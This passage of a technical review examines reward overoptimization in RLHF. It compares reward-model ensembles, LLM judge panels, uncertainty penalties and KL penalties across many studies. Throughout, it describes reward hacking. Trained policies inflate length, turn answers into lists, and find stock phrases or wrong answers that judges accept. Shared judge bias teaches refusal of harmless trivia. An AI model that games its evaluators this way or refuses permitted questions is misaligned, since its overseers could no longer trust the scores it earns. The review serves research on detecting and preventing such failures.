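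The gold reward is also an incomplete measure of quality because it misses some things that people would care about. Coste and colleagues describe the conservative policies' sample answers as strong, but the policy trained with the variance-weighted rule placed Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A policy this small will get facts wrong under any training method, but the gold reward rose even though the policy gave such answers.

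### What a twentyfold smaller weight means

The weights 0.2 and 0.01 are those at which overoptimization disappeared, not those that gave the most gold reward, so the drop between them does not show a twentyfold increase in freedom. With noisy labels, a single reward model also achieved its best final gold reward at 0.01, even though it overoptimized there. A developer who cared only about final gold reward would therefore have chosen 0.01 with either a single reward model or a conservative ensemble.

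A smaller weight doesn't imply a larger divergence either. The best policy under the penalty depends only on the reward divided by beta. If a conservative rule shrank every difference in reward twentyfold, training with beta at 0.01 would have the same optimum, and so the same divergence, as training on the original reward with beta at 0.2.

The outcome is much better if the rule shrinks only the exploits' rewards. Suppose the reference model gives an exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit's reward leads the alternatives' by 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.2, the exploit's share in the optimal policy is 2.7%. To keep the same share at a weight of 0.01, the ensemble has to cut the lead to 0.01 points, a 95% reduction. A good answer that all the members agree on keeps its full lead, which counts twenty times as much at the smaller weight. This selective correction would enlarge the divergence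 budget.

Coste and colleagues' measurements of disagreement fit this account but don't prove it. When they trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during the run, compared with only about 20% under the variance-weighted rule with lambda at 0.1. The policy had evidently kept to answers on which the members agreed. Those could be good new answers or answers much like the ones it gave before training.

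### How far the policies moved

The final divergence would help to distinguish these possibilities. Coste and colleagues plot gold reward against divergence and say that most PPO runs stayed below 150. They cut off the curves for longer runs there for legibility. An appendix shows the full curves for single reward models at different penalty weights, but they don't list the final divergence of each ensemble's run.

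Even the figure of 150 is uncertain, because they estimated the divergence by averaging half the squared log-ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the initial model's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommends this estimate for its low noise but shows that it becomes too high as the distributions move further apart. In an example with two bell curves, the error was 0.2% at a true divergence of 0.005 nats and 25% at 0.5 nats.

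The error can be very large at greater distances. As written, the formula uses log-ratios for whole answers. In that case an estimate of 150 means a true divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. If the code instead computed the estimate for each token and added the results, the true figure could be much closer to 150. It would be about 120 nats if the divergence were spread evenly over 256 tokens, the longest answer allowed, and the error were the same as for the bell curves in Schulman's example. The whole-answer calculation puts the policies at no more than about twice the best-of-n ceiling, while the per-token example puts them at about fourteen times. Comparisons between curves in the same plot are less affected, since all the PPO runs used the same estimate.

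In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a similar set-up with a smaller policy and a KL penalty weight of only 0.0001. With a single reward model, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. They then repeated the process, each time collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, retraining the reward model and starting the policy afresh. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence.

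Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from all the rounds, but this was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. Retraining one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Increasing the proxies from 70 million to 160 million parameters considerably improved both the mean and the worst-case rule, and by the fourth round both came close to the retrained model's result. In these experiments, fresh comparisons did more than the ensemble to let the policy move farther without losing gold reward.

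## Ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences

The ensembles in the synthetic test learned from a gold reward model's labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles mainly on human comparisons and reached a more negative conclusion. Their ensembles reduced reward hacking, but some exploits raised every member's score, so combining the scores did not stop them.

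### Equally accurate models that disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and their sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that the article supports. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and for the third from examples labelled for whether one text supports another.

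The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed when each had to choose the best of 64 new summaries. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

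Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The comparisons do not determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar answers, so those scores depend partly on the random seed. On average, a model scored the summary it chose 2.21 points above a random one. Models with the same pretraining scored the improvement at 1.96 points, and models with different pretraining at 1.68. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore error that models with different pretraining did not share, though models with the same pretraining shared some of it. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

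An ensemble relies on this disagreement, but its members' scores have to be comparable. Adding a constant to all of a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts, so the lowest of five scores might come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

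### What the ensembles gained

Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either only in fine-tuning or in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model, used as the evaluator, preferred the highest-scoring of 64 summaries to an ordinary sample from the starting policy. Ensemble scores in the table are the average of the members' scores.

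| Size of each reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Different pretraining helped at every size, but using a larger reward model also helped. A single model with 3 billion parameters did as well as five models with 770 million each, or 3.9 billion in total. The combining rule made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. In the synthetic test, by contrast, the conservative rules had clearly beaten the mean in reinforcement learning.

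For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty weight. The evaluator's average scores on the helpfulness task show how far each kind of reward model allowed them to weaken the penalty:

| Size of each reward model | KL penalty weight | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
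| 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 3 billion | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With the smallest reward models, the best KL penalty weight was 0.1 for a single model and 0.05 for the ensemble with different pretraining. Halving the weight again lowered the ensemble's score. With the largest models, the single model's score had started to fall at 0.01, while both ensembles' scores were still rising. Since 0.01 was the lowest weight tested, the experiment cannot show whether the ensembles would still have scored well without a penalty.

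These results are some evidence that ensembles allow a larger divergence budget. The ensembles with different pretraining also gave the most reward at the same KL divergence. But the T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to choose between answers from the trained policy and the starting policy. The ensembles did better on this test too, but it revealed more hacking than the T5 evaluator had, with win rates falling as the policies moved farther from the starting policy. The T5 scores therefore probably overstate how much the budget grew.

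### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers differed sharply from both the starting policy's answers and the preference data. They compared policies trained on single reward models with policies trained on an ensemble with different pretraining, and found the same changes in both:

- On the helpfulness task, about half the answers became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them.
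- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but nothing close to this.
- Training for factuality made news summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the figures cannot get them wrong.

All these runs had a KL penalty. The lists became common at a weight of 0.05, and the T5 evaluator's score still rose when Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the penalty further. Of the Reddit policies trained on that kind of ensemble, the one with the doubled summaries scored highest. A developer who relied on this evaluator to set the penalty would have accepted both exploits.

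Eisenstein and colleagues explain these failures by how reward models extrapolate. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the line between good and bad in their training data, but they tend to underestimate it far away. Suppose five reward models mistakenly add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 50 extra characters. The summaries they trained on differ little in length, so the error hardly matters there. If a policy then adds 200 characters, the models' scores rise by between 3.2 and 4.8 points. The scores are now further apart, but the standard deviation of these increases is less than 0.6, so subtracting it from the mean still leaves a gain of 3.4 points. Even the worst-case rule rewards the extra length with 3.2 points. It would discourage length only if at least one model penalized it.

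A KL penalty would limit the same exploit without information about length, but it would not correct the reward model's error. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore regard KL regularization and better reward models as complementary. They want a policy to move away from the reference model where the reward is trustworthy, but a uniform penalty discourages this. They also point out that staying close to the reference model does not guarantee answers like those the reward model was trained on, since the answers in the preference data often come from a different model.

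### How much another member adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J members make errors of the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big),\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

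J<sub>eff</sub> is the number of fully independent members that would do as well as the ensemble. In Afrin and Shihab's audit with real reward models, an ensemble of four had a J<sub>eff</sub> of about 1.5. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, ten members would have a J<sub>eff</sub> of 1.7, and no ensemble, however large, could exceed 1.8. The true J<sub>eff</sub> values may be somewhat higher, because the audit measured errors against another learned model, whose noise looks like an error that all the members share.

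Disagreement among ensemble members is also a poor indicator of errors they share. If J members' errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. With five members, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduces this disagreement from 0.8σ² to 0.08σ², but raises the variance of the error in their mean score from 0.2σ² to 0.92σ². An uncertainty penalty proportional to disagreement would therefore shrink tenfold even though the ensemble had become much less reliable.

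Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores alone can reveal an error that all of them share. If five models each give an answer 7 points, it may deserve 7, or it may deserve 2 and be overrated by 5 in every model. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a test with a known answer, can distinguish the two cases.

In their own experiment, combining reward models still helped. A small language model that rarely found the right answer made 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored each attempt. The attempt with the highest mean score was correct on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than when a single reward model chose the attempt, on average. None of the five other ways of combining the scores, which included taking the minimum and penalizing uncertainty, was reliably better than the mean.

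### Members that differ in more than their seed

Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles might have failed because their members were too similar. Even members pretrained with different seeds had the same architecture, source of web text and preference comparisons. Since varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, greater differences between members could help even more. Several later experiments tried more varied ensembles.

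In the iterated experiments of Wolf and colleagues, training each member on the answers of a different policy did not help much. Averaging the members' weights into a single model generally did no better than averaging their scores. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) instead built the variety into one reward model. They copied parts of its network into eight "experts", trained these on human preferences so that they specialized, and merged them back into one network. In reinforcement learning, the best versions generally achieved a higher gold reward than ensembles of four models with different seeds. The gold reward still declined after its peak, even with a KL penalty weight of 0.01.

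Language models from different developers differ far more than copies of T5 do. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used four of them as judges without a KL penalty, which makes it the most direct test of whether a diverse ensemble can replace the penalty. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. Frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, together with the Qwen model itself, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. This rule is fairly conservative, since three estimates of 99% and one of 1% give the same reward as four estimates of 31%.

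When Rentschler and Roberts used the Qwen model as the only judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed when they trained for much longer. With four judges, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found empty formulas that most of the judges accepted. In the single-judge run, such formulas included stock assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which changed during training, so a fully frozen panel might have delayed the collapse somewhat.

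Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that exploits learned from one judge can work on others. A Qwen model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to mathematics problems, which it had to give without written reasoning. Its approval rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to Qwen and to Llama and Gemma judges, which were not used in the training. An answer counted as accepted only if all three judges approved it, which is the worst-case rule for yes-or-no verdicts. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 55% in one run and to 65% on average over three runs. Training a policy on the three judges' joint verdict did not solve the problem either.

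Correlated errors among the judges explain only part of the failure. In the run with 55%, all three judges approved 581 wrong answers. If their errors had been independent and each judge had kept its own approval rate, all three would still have approved about 497. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing to every judge, so requiring all three to agree gave little protection.

Judges can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", with language models from several developers as judges. They made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. On one set of questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority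 vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On other such questions not used in training, the models trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

This happened with a KL penalty weight of 0.2, so neither the penalty nor the panel prevented it. The penalty did protect against other damage. When Yue and Vance removed it, between 22% and 94% of the models' answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge. For safety training, their result suggests that judges that share a bias against a harmless kind of request could teach a model to refuse all such requests. But Yue and Vance did not find this pattern in their one attempt with a refusal task, because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

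*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that different evaluators do not necessarily make independent errors. It recommends testing whether exploits of one panel member also work on the others and checking the quality of the finished task, as well as measuring how well the members agree.

The most effective remedies in these experiments gave the judges better information. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the training problems, which largely prevented the late collapse even with a single judge. Zhou made a judge commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer, which cut its approval of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. When Zhou used such verdicts as the training reward, the judge approved no wrong answers during training. Both methods need problems with one correct answer, and Zhou's also needs a judge that can solve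 most of them. Many different responses to a dangerous request can be safe, so a developer would need another source of reliable verdicts, such as careful human judgements on a small share of the prompts.

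## Penalties for uncertain rewards

An ensemble needs several reward models in memory, and its members can agree on answers that they all overrate. Other methods use one large network to estimate a reward's uncertainty, then subtract that estimate from the reward. They try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. A good estimate is also distance-aware, meaning it grows as answers become less like those in the preference data. A 2026 method hedges against a total amount of error instead of estimating uncertainty for individual answers. Some of these methods have raised the gold reward without a KL penalty, but none has clearly let the policy move farther before the gold reward falls.

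### Small adapters trained to differ

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an ensemble from small additions to one reward model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Five sets of these corrections can share one network. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the whole ensemble trained only 1.25% of the parameters.

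Adapters on the same network tend to give similar scores, so Zhai and colleagues added a training term to make them more different. It stacks the A matrices of all the adapters into one matrix and rewards a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two adapters whose A matrices have one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The term makes the adapters respond to different features of an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors differ, and all of them inherit any error in the frozen network.

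The method, UP-RLHF, subtracts the standard deviation of the N adapters' scores and keeps the KL penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\beta_1\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta_2\,u(x,y),\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_n (r_n-\bar r)^2}.$$

Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weak on some bad answers. If the reference model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and the policy gives it 0.5% of the time, the log-ratio is −0.69, so the penalty raises that answer's reward. If the reward model also overrates the answer, neither the reward nor the penalty discourages it. In training, however, they used the square of the log-ratio, which cannot be negative, so their version of the KL penalty already avoided part of this weakness.

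They tested the uncertainty penalty (UP-RLHF) on Reddit summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 350-million-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Training on the adapters' mean score led to significant overoptimization, but they saw none with the uncertainty penalty across four random seeds. UP-RLHF also achieved higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF, both on the summaries and on helpful dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Part of that advantage may come from a more accurate mean score, since on the dialogue data the adapters picked the preferred answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a fully fine-tuned reward model.

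The only ablation of UP-RLHF removes the uncertainty penalty and keeps the KL penalty, so the experiment shows that the uncertainty penalty helps alongside a KL penalty but not what it would do alone. On the summaries, UP-RLHF reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF at a lower KL divergence. Gaining more reward per nat of divergence is useful, but it doesn't show that the policy can safely diverge further.

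The diversity term improved the uncertainty signal by making the adapters' disagreement rise gradually. Without it, disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats, which made good answers hard to tell from the overoptimized ones that appeared between roughly 50 and 100 nats.

### Distance from the preference data

A reward model turns each answer into an embedding e, a list of numbers from its last layer, and multiplies it by learned weights φ to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), compute the uncertainty of a score directly from the embedding:

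$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}.$$

The sum runs over the answers in the preference data, λ is a constant that keeps M invertible, and b scales the estimate. Uncertainty is small in directions where the training answers varied a lot, because M is large in those directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true reward lies within U plus a constant of the predicted reward. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and treats the true reward as nearly linear in the embedding.

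M contains embeddings but no labels. The formula therefore measures how many training answers lay in a direction, regardless of how accurately people judged them. It cannot detect a bias that all the labellers shared.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The preference data contain 99 answers at (1, 0, 0), three at (0, 1, 0) and three at (0, 0, 1). With λ = 1, M is a diagonal matrix with entries 100, 4 and 4. Let the learned weights be (2, 1, 1) and b be 2:

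| Answer | Embedding | True reward | Predicted reward | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Exploit in a sparse direction | (1, 4, 0) | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Exploit in a familiar direction | (3, 0, 0) | 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| New safe behaviour | (1, 0, 4) | 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The penalty handles the exploit in the sparse direction almost perfectly. It grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved in that direction. Ensembles of similar models don't guarantee this growth.

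If the first number measures confidence and people mostly preferred confident answers, the familiar exploit might be a falsehood stated very confidently. The data determine the weight on that number precisely, so the estimated uncertainty is low. But the embedding doesn't separate confident truths from confident falsehoods, and no choice of weights would fix that. A larger b doesn't help much either, because the familiar exploit scores higher than the ordinary answer until b reaches 20, and at that value the new safe behaviour scores −34.

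### Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

Zhang and colleagues could have subtracted U from each answer's reward, and they tested that version too. Their main method, AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), looks for weights φ that are consistent with the preference data and make the policy look as bad as possible. It compares the policy with a set of reference answers, such as the answers that people preferred in the dataset. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of these answers. The worst weights in the confidence region then have a simple effect:

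$$\max_{\pi}\;\hat\phi^{\top}g-b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the policy's predicted advantage over the reference answers, and the second is the uncertainty of that advantage. AdvPO averages over answers before taking the square root, so it never deducts more than a penalty on each answer would. If half the answers move 4 units one way in a sparse direction and half move 4 units the other way, a penalty on each answer would deduct about 4 points from every answer, while AdvPO would deduct nothing because the average hasn't moved.

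This leniency can let a rare exploit through. AdvPO penalizes an answer only to the extent that it lies in the direction of the average shift. If the exploit in the sparse direction appears on 1% of prompts and the policy has changed in no other way, the exploit's penalty is still 4.0 points. If most answers have also moved one unit in the third direction, g is about (0, 0.04, 1) and the penalty drops to 0.16. An exploit confined to a rare kind of dangerous request could lose most of its penalty in the same way.

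Zhang and colleagues ran a synthetic test with no KL penalty (beta = 0). The policy and the proxy reward model had 7 billion parameters each, the gold reward models had 13 billion, and 30% of the proxy's training labels were wrong. Over 1,500 steps, ordinary PPO overoptimized on both dialogues and summaries, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high on both. This is direct evidence that an uncertainty penalty can prevent reward hacking without a KL penalty.

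The AdvPO policies also stayed at a small KL divergence from the initial policy. Zhang and colleagues present this as a merit, because the policy remained where the reward was reliable. For deeper safety training it is a drawback, or at least leaves open whether a policy trained with AdvPO could safely move farther. The test shows only that AdvPO can limit how far a policy moves without a KL penalty.

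They also compared the uncertainty estimates with the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO training. The correlation was 0.98 on dialogues and 0.99 on summaries. For an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, it was 0.79 and −0.59 respectively, and for three 7-billion-parameter models, 0.98 and 0.91. Correlations this close to 1 are presumably between averages over many answers. Anything that rises steadily during training would correlate well with a gap that also rises, so the figures are weaker evidence that the estimates can identify overrated answers within a batch.

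For the tests with human preference data, Zhang and colleagues set beta to 0.05 for every method. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it contradicted itself or declared a tie. The table gives the share of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost:

| Opponent of AdvPO | Dialogues: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
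| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Five LoRA reward models, penalty for disagreement | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| Three 7-billion-parameter reward models, penalty for disagreement | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60% / 33% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

The reference answers probably account for much of the gain on summaries. AdvPO's lead on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them, and with 100 prompts a 16-point lead could be chance. The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, while for AdvPO they also required that the uncertainty had not been rising continuously, which is a form of early stopping. The LoRA ensemble, their reimplementation of UP-RLHF's adapters, performed poorly even though they kept the better of two versions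 on each dataset, which is a reason for caution about UP-RLHF.

### Hedging against regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make no estimate of which answers have uncertain rewards. They assume that the errors in the scores of all possible answers to a prompt add up to at most δ points, and that these errors could fall anywhere. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) would maximize the policy's reward in the worst such case. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), minimizes the worst-case regret, the reward that the policy loses compared with the best policy for the same true rewards. If answer i has score r<sub>i</sub> and the policy gives it with probability π<sub>i</sub>, the worst-case regret is

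$$\delta+\max_i\,(r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i \pi_i r_i .$$

In the worst case, the whole error falls on one high-scoring answer that the policy rarely gives, and that answer is really δ points better than its score. For a policy that nearly always gives one answer, this error does as much harm as overrating its usual answer by δ.

If three answers score 3, 2 and 0 and δ is 2, DRRO gives the first answer 75% of the probability and the second 25%. When δ is 8, the shares are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and they approach equality as δ grows. DRO deducts δ times the probability of the policy's most likely answer, so when δ is 2 it splits the probability equally between the first two answers.

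Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO earns at least as much true reward as DRO if the proxy ranks every answer correctly. But a policy without any safeguard would then do best, by always giving the top answer. Reward hacking occurs when the ranking is wrong. If the answer with a score of 3 is an exploit worth nothing, and the other scores are right, DRRO earns 0.5 points and DRO earns 1. If an exploit scores 5 points more than the only alternative, DRRO gives it all the probability until δ exceeds 5, and still gives it 75% when δ is 10.

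In training, DRRO adds a bonus to the reward instead of making a deduction. For each prompt the policy writes G answers, and answer k receives

$$\tilde r_k=r_k+\delta\,G\,w_k p_k,\qquad w_k\propto\frac{1}{p_k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_k-\delta p_k}{\tau}\Big),$$

where p<sub>k</sub> is its share of the group's total probability, the weights w<sub>k</sub> add up to one, τ controls how widely the bonus spreads, and δ is now on a scale suited to the group. The bonus is largest for answers that score well and are improbable under the current policy. A rare safe behaviour with a high score would receive it, but so would a rare exploit.

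Wang and colleagues tested DRRO with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, five seeds per method and a KL penalty of zero in every run. The proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of answer pairs. The table gives the highest gold reward, as a gain over the initial policy, and the KL divergence where it occurred:

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 nats |
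| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 nats |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 nats |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33.3 nats |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 32.5 nats |

DRRO gained more gold reward than GRPO, the algorithm it modifies, but its gold reward peaked at a KL divergence about 6 nats lower. Wang and colleagues note that every method can deteriorate after moving too far from the initial policy. Without a KL penalty, DRRO therefore still needs early stopping, and it did not allow more divergence than GRPO. The researchers also tuned DRRO's settings with the help of the gold reward model. The ensemble's low score may be weak evidence about ensembles in general, since its five members were small language models trained for a single pass over the data.

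With a weaker proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, the methods differed more and overoptimized more. At 95.2% agreement, they did about equally well because there were few errors in the reward to guard against.

### Whether correcting the reward removes the need for a KL limit

Wang and colleagues argue against the KL penalty in general, because training with it amounts to maximizing the same faulty proxy over a smaller set of policies. The penalty limits the damage an error in the reward can do, but the policy still moves towards the error as far as the penalty allows. They therefore call the penalty a last-resort hedge and prefer to correct the reward. They also note that recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the penalty. However, at least one of those runs took its reward from rules that check answers, which may leave less to exploit than a learned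 reward model.

The earlier example of the flattering non-answer supports their view, but only if the deduction falls on the non-answer. UP-RLHF assumes that the reward is wrong where the adapters disagree, and AdvPO assumes this where the embeddings are unfamiliar. DRRO makes no assumption about where the errors are, but it can't single out an exploit either. If the assumption behind UP-RLHF or AdvPO fails and there is no KL penalty, nothing else in the objective limits the damage.

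A KL limit needs no such assumption, as an inequality in the same paper shows. If h is the size of the reward model's error on an answer, then for any positive λ

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big].$$

Suppose the reward model is wrong by 10 points on one in a thousand of the reference model's answers and right on the rest. With λ at 1, the last term is 3.1, so a policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model can't have an average error above 5.1 points. This bound is loose, and it is useless for heavy-tailed errors, which make the last term very large or infinite. But it doesn't require knowing which answers the reward model gets wrong.

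Wang and colleagues use this inequality to set δ. In their best runs, δ was ten times the measured KL divergence from the initial policy, so DRRO allowed for more error in the proxy reward as the policy moved away. The divergence therefore still affects training, although it no longer reduces the reward directly. The version with a fixed δ performed worse.

### Unfamiliar but safe behaviour

A penalty for uncertain rewards can discourage new safe behaviour much as a KL penalty does. Zhai and colleagues derive their penalty as a substitute for a KL penalty that would measure distance from the distribution of the training data, which nobody can compute. Their penalty raised the gold reward but lowered the proxy reward, and they suggest that it keeps the policy from exploring unfamiliar answers, whether good or bad.

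A KL penalty discourages behaviour that the reference model rarely showed, while an embedding-based penalty discourages behaviour unlike the examples in the preference data. For instance, returning to a refusal halfway through a harmful answer might be very rare under the reference model but common in the preference data, if developers had included such answers on purpose. The KL penalty would then discourage the model from learning this behaviour, while the embedding-based penalty would have little effect.

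In the three-number example, 96 more training answers at (0, 0, 1) would raise the last entry of M from 4 to 100. The safe behaviour's penalty would fall from 4.0 to 0.8 and its score would rise from 2.0 to 5.2, while the exploit in the sparse direction would keep its full penalty. A KL penalty on the safe behaviour would stay the same however many answers were labelled.

AdvPO can also favour the safe behaviour through its reference answers. It penalizes the distance between the average embedding of those answers and that of the policy's answers, so it also anchors the policy, but developers choose the anchor. Reference answers that recover from a harmful opening would pull the policy towards recovering. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Their dialogue comparisons judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, on complete answers. Neither UP-RLHF nor DRRO has been tested on how a model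 continues after a harmful opening.

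## A separate harm-cost model with a constraint

Uncertainty penalties target errors within a single reward. Another approach limits harm with a separate cost model instead of including it in that reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that much later work builds on. It kept the KL penalty, and so did later papers that changed the limit, how it was enforced, or the cost model. There is little evidence that a constraint can replace the penalty, but it might let safety training change a model more while the penalty stays in place.

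### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Someone picking the better of two answers to a dangerous request must weigh helpfulness against safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate judgements of each. Crowdworkers first labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately by helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when a single judgement had to cover both.

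The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model C learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the more harmful answer of a pair, y<sub>l</sub> is the less harmful one, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which only trains the model to rank the two answers. The other two terms push the model's output above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

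The labels are needed because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, so a limit on it would be arbitrary. With the labels, a cost of zero corresponds to a hypothetical answer on the border between safe and unsafe. A cost of 2 means the model predicts an 88% chance that people would find the answer more harmful than that borderline one. The cost measures how reliably people would rank the answer as harmful, which is not quite the same as how severe the harm would be.

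### The limit and its multiplier

Ideally, every answer the policy could give would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

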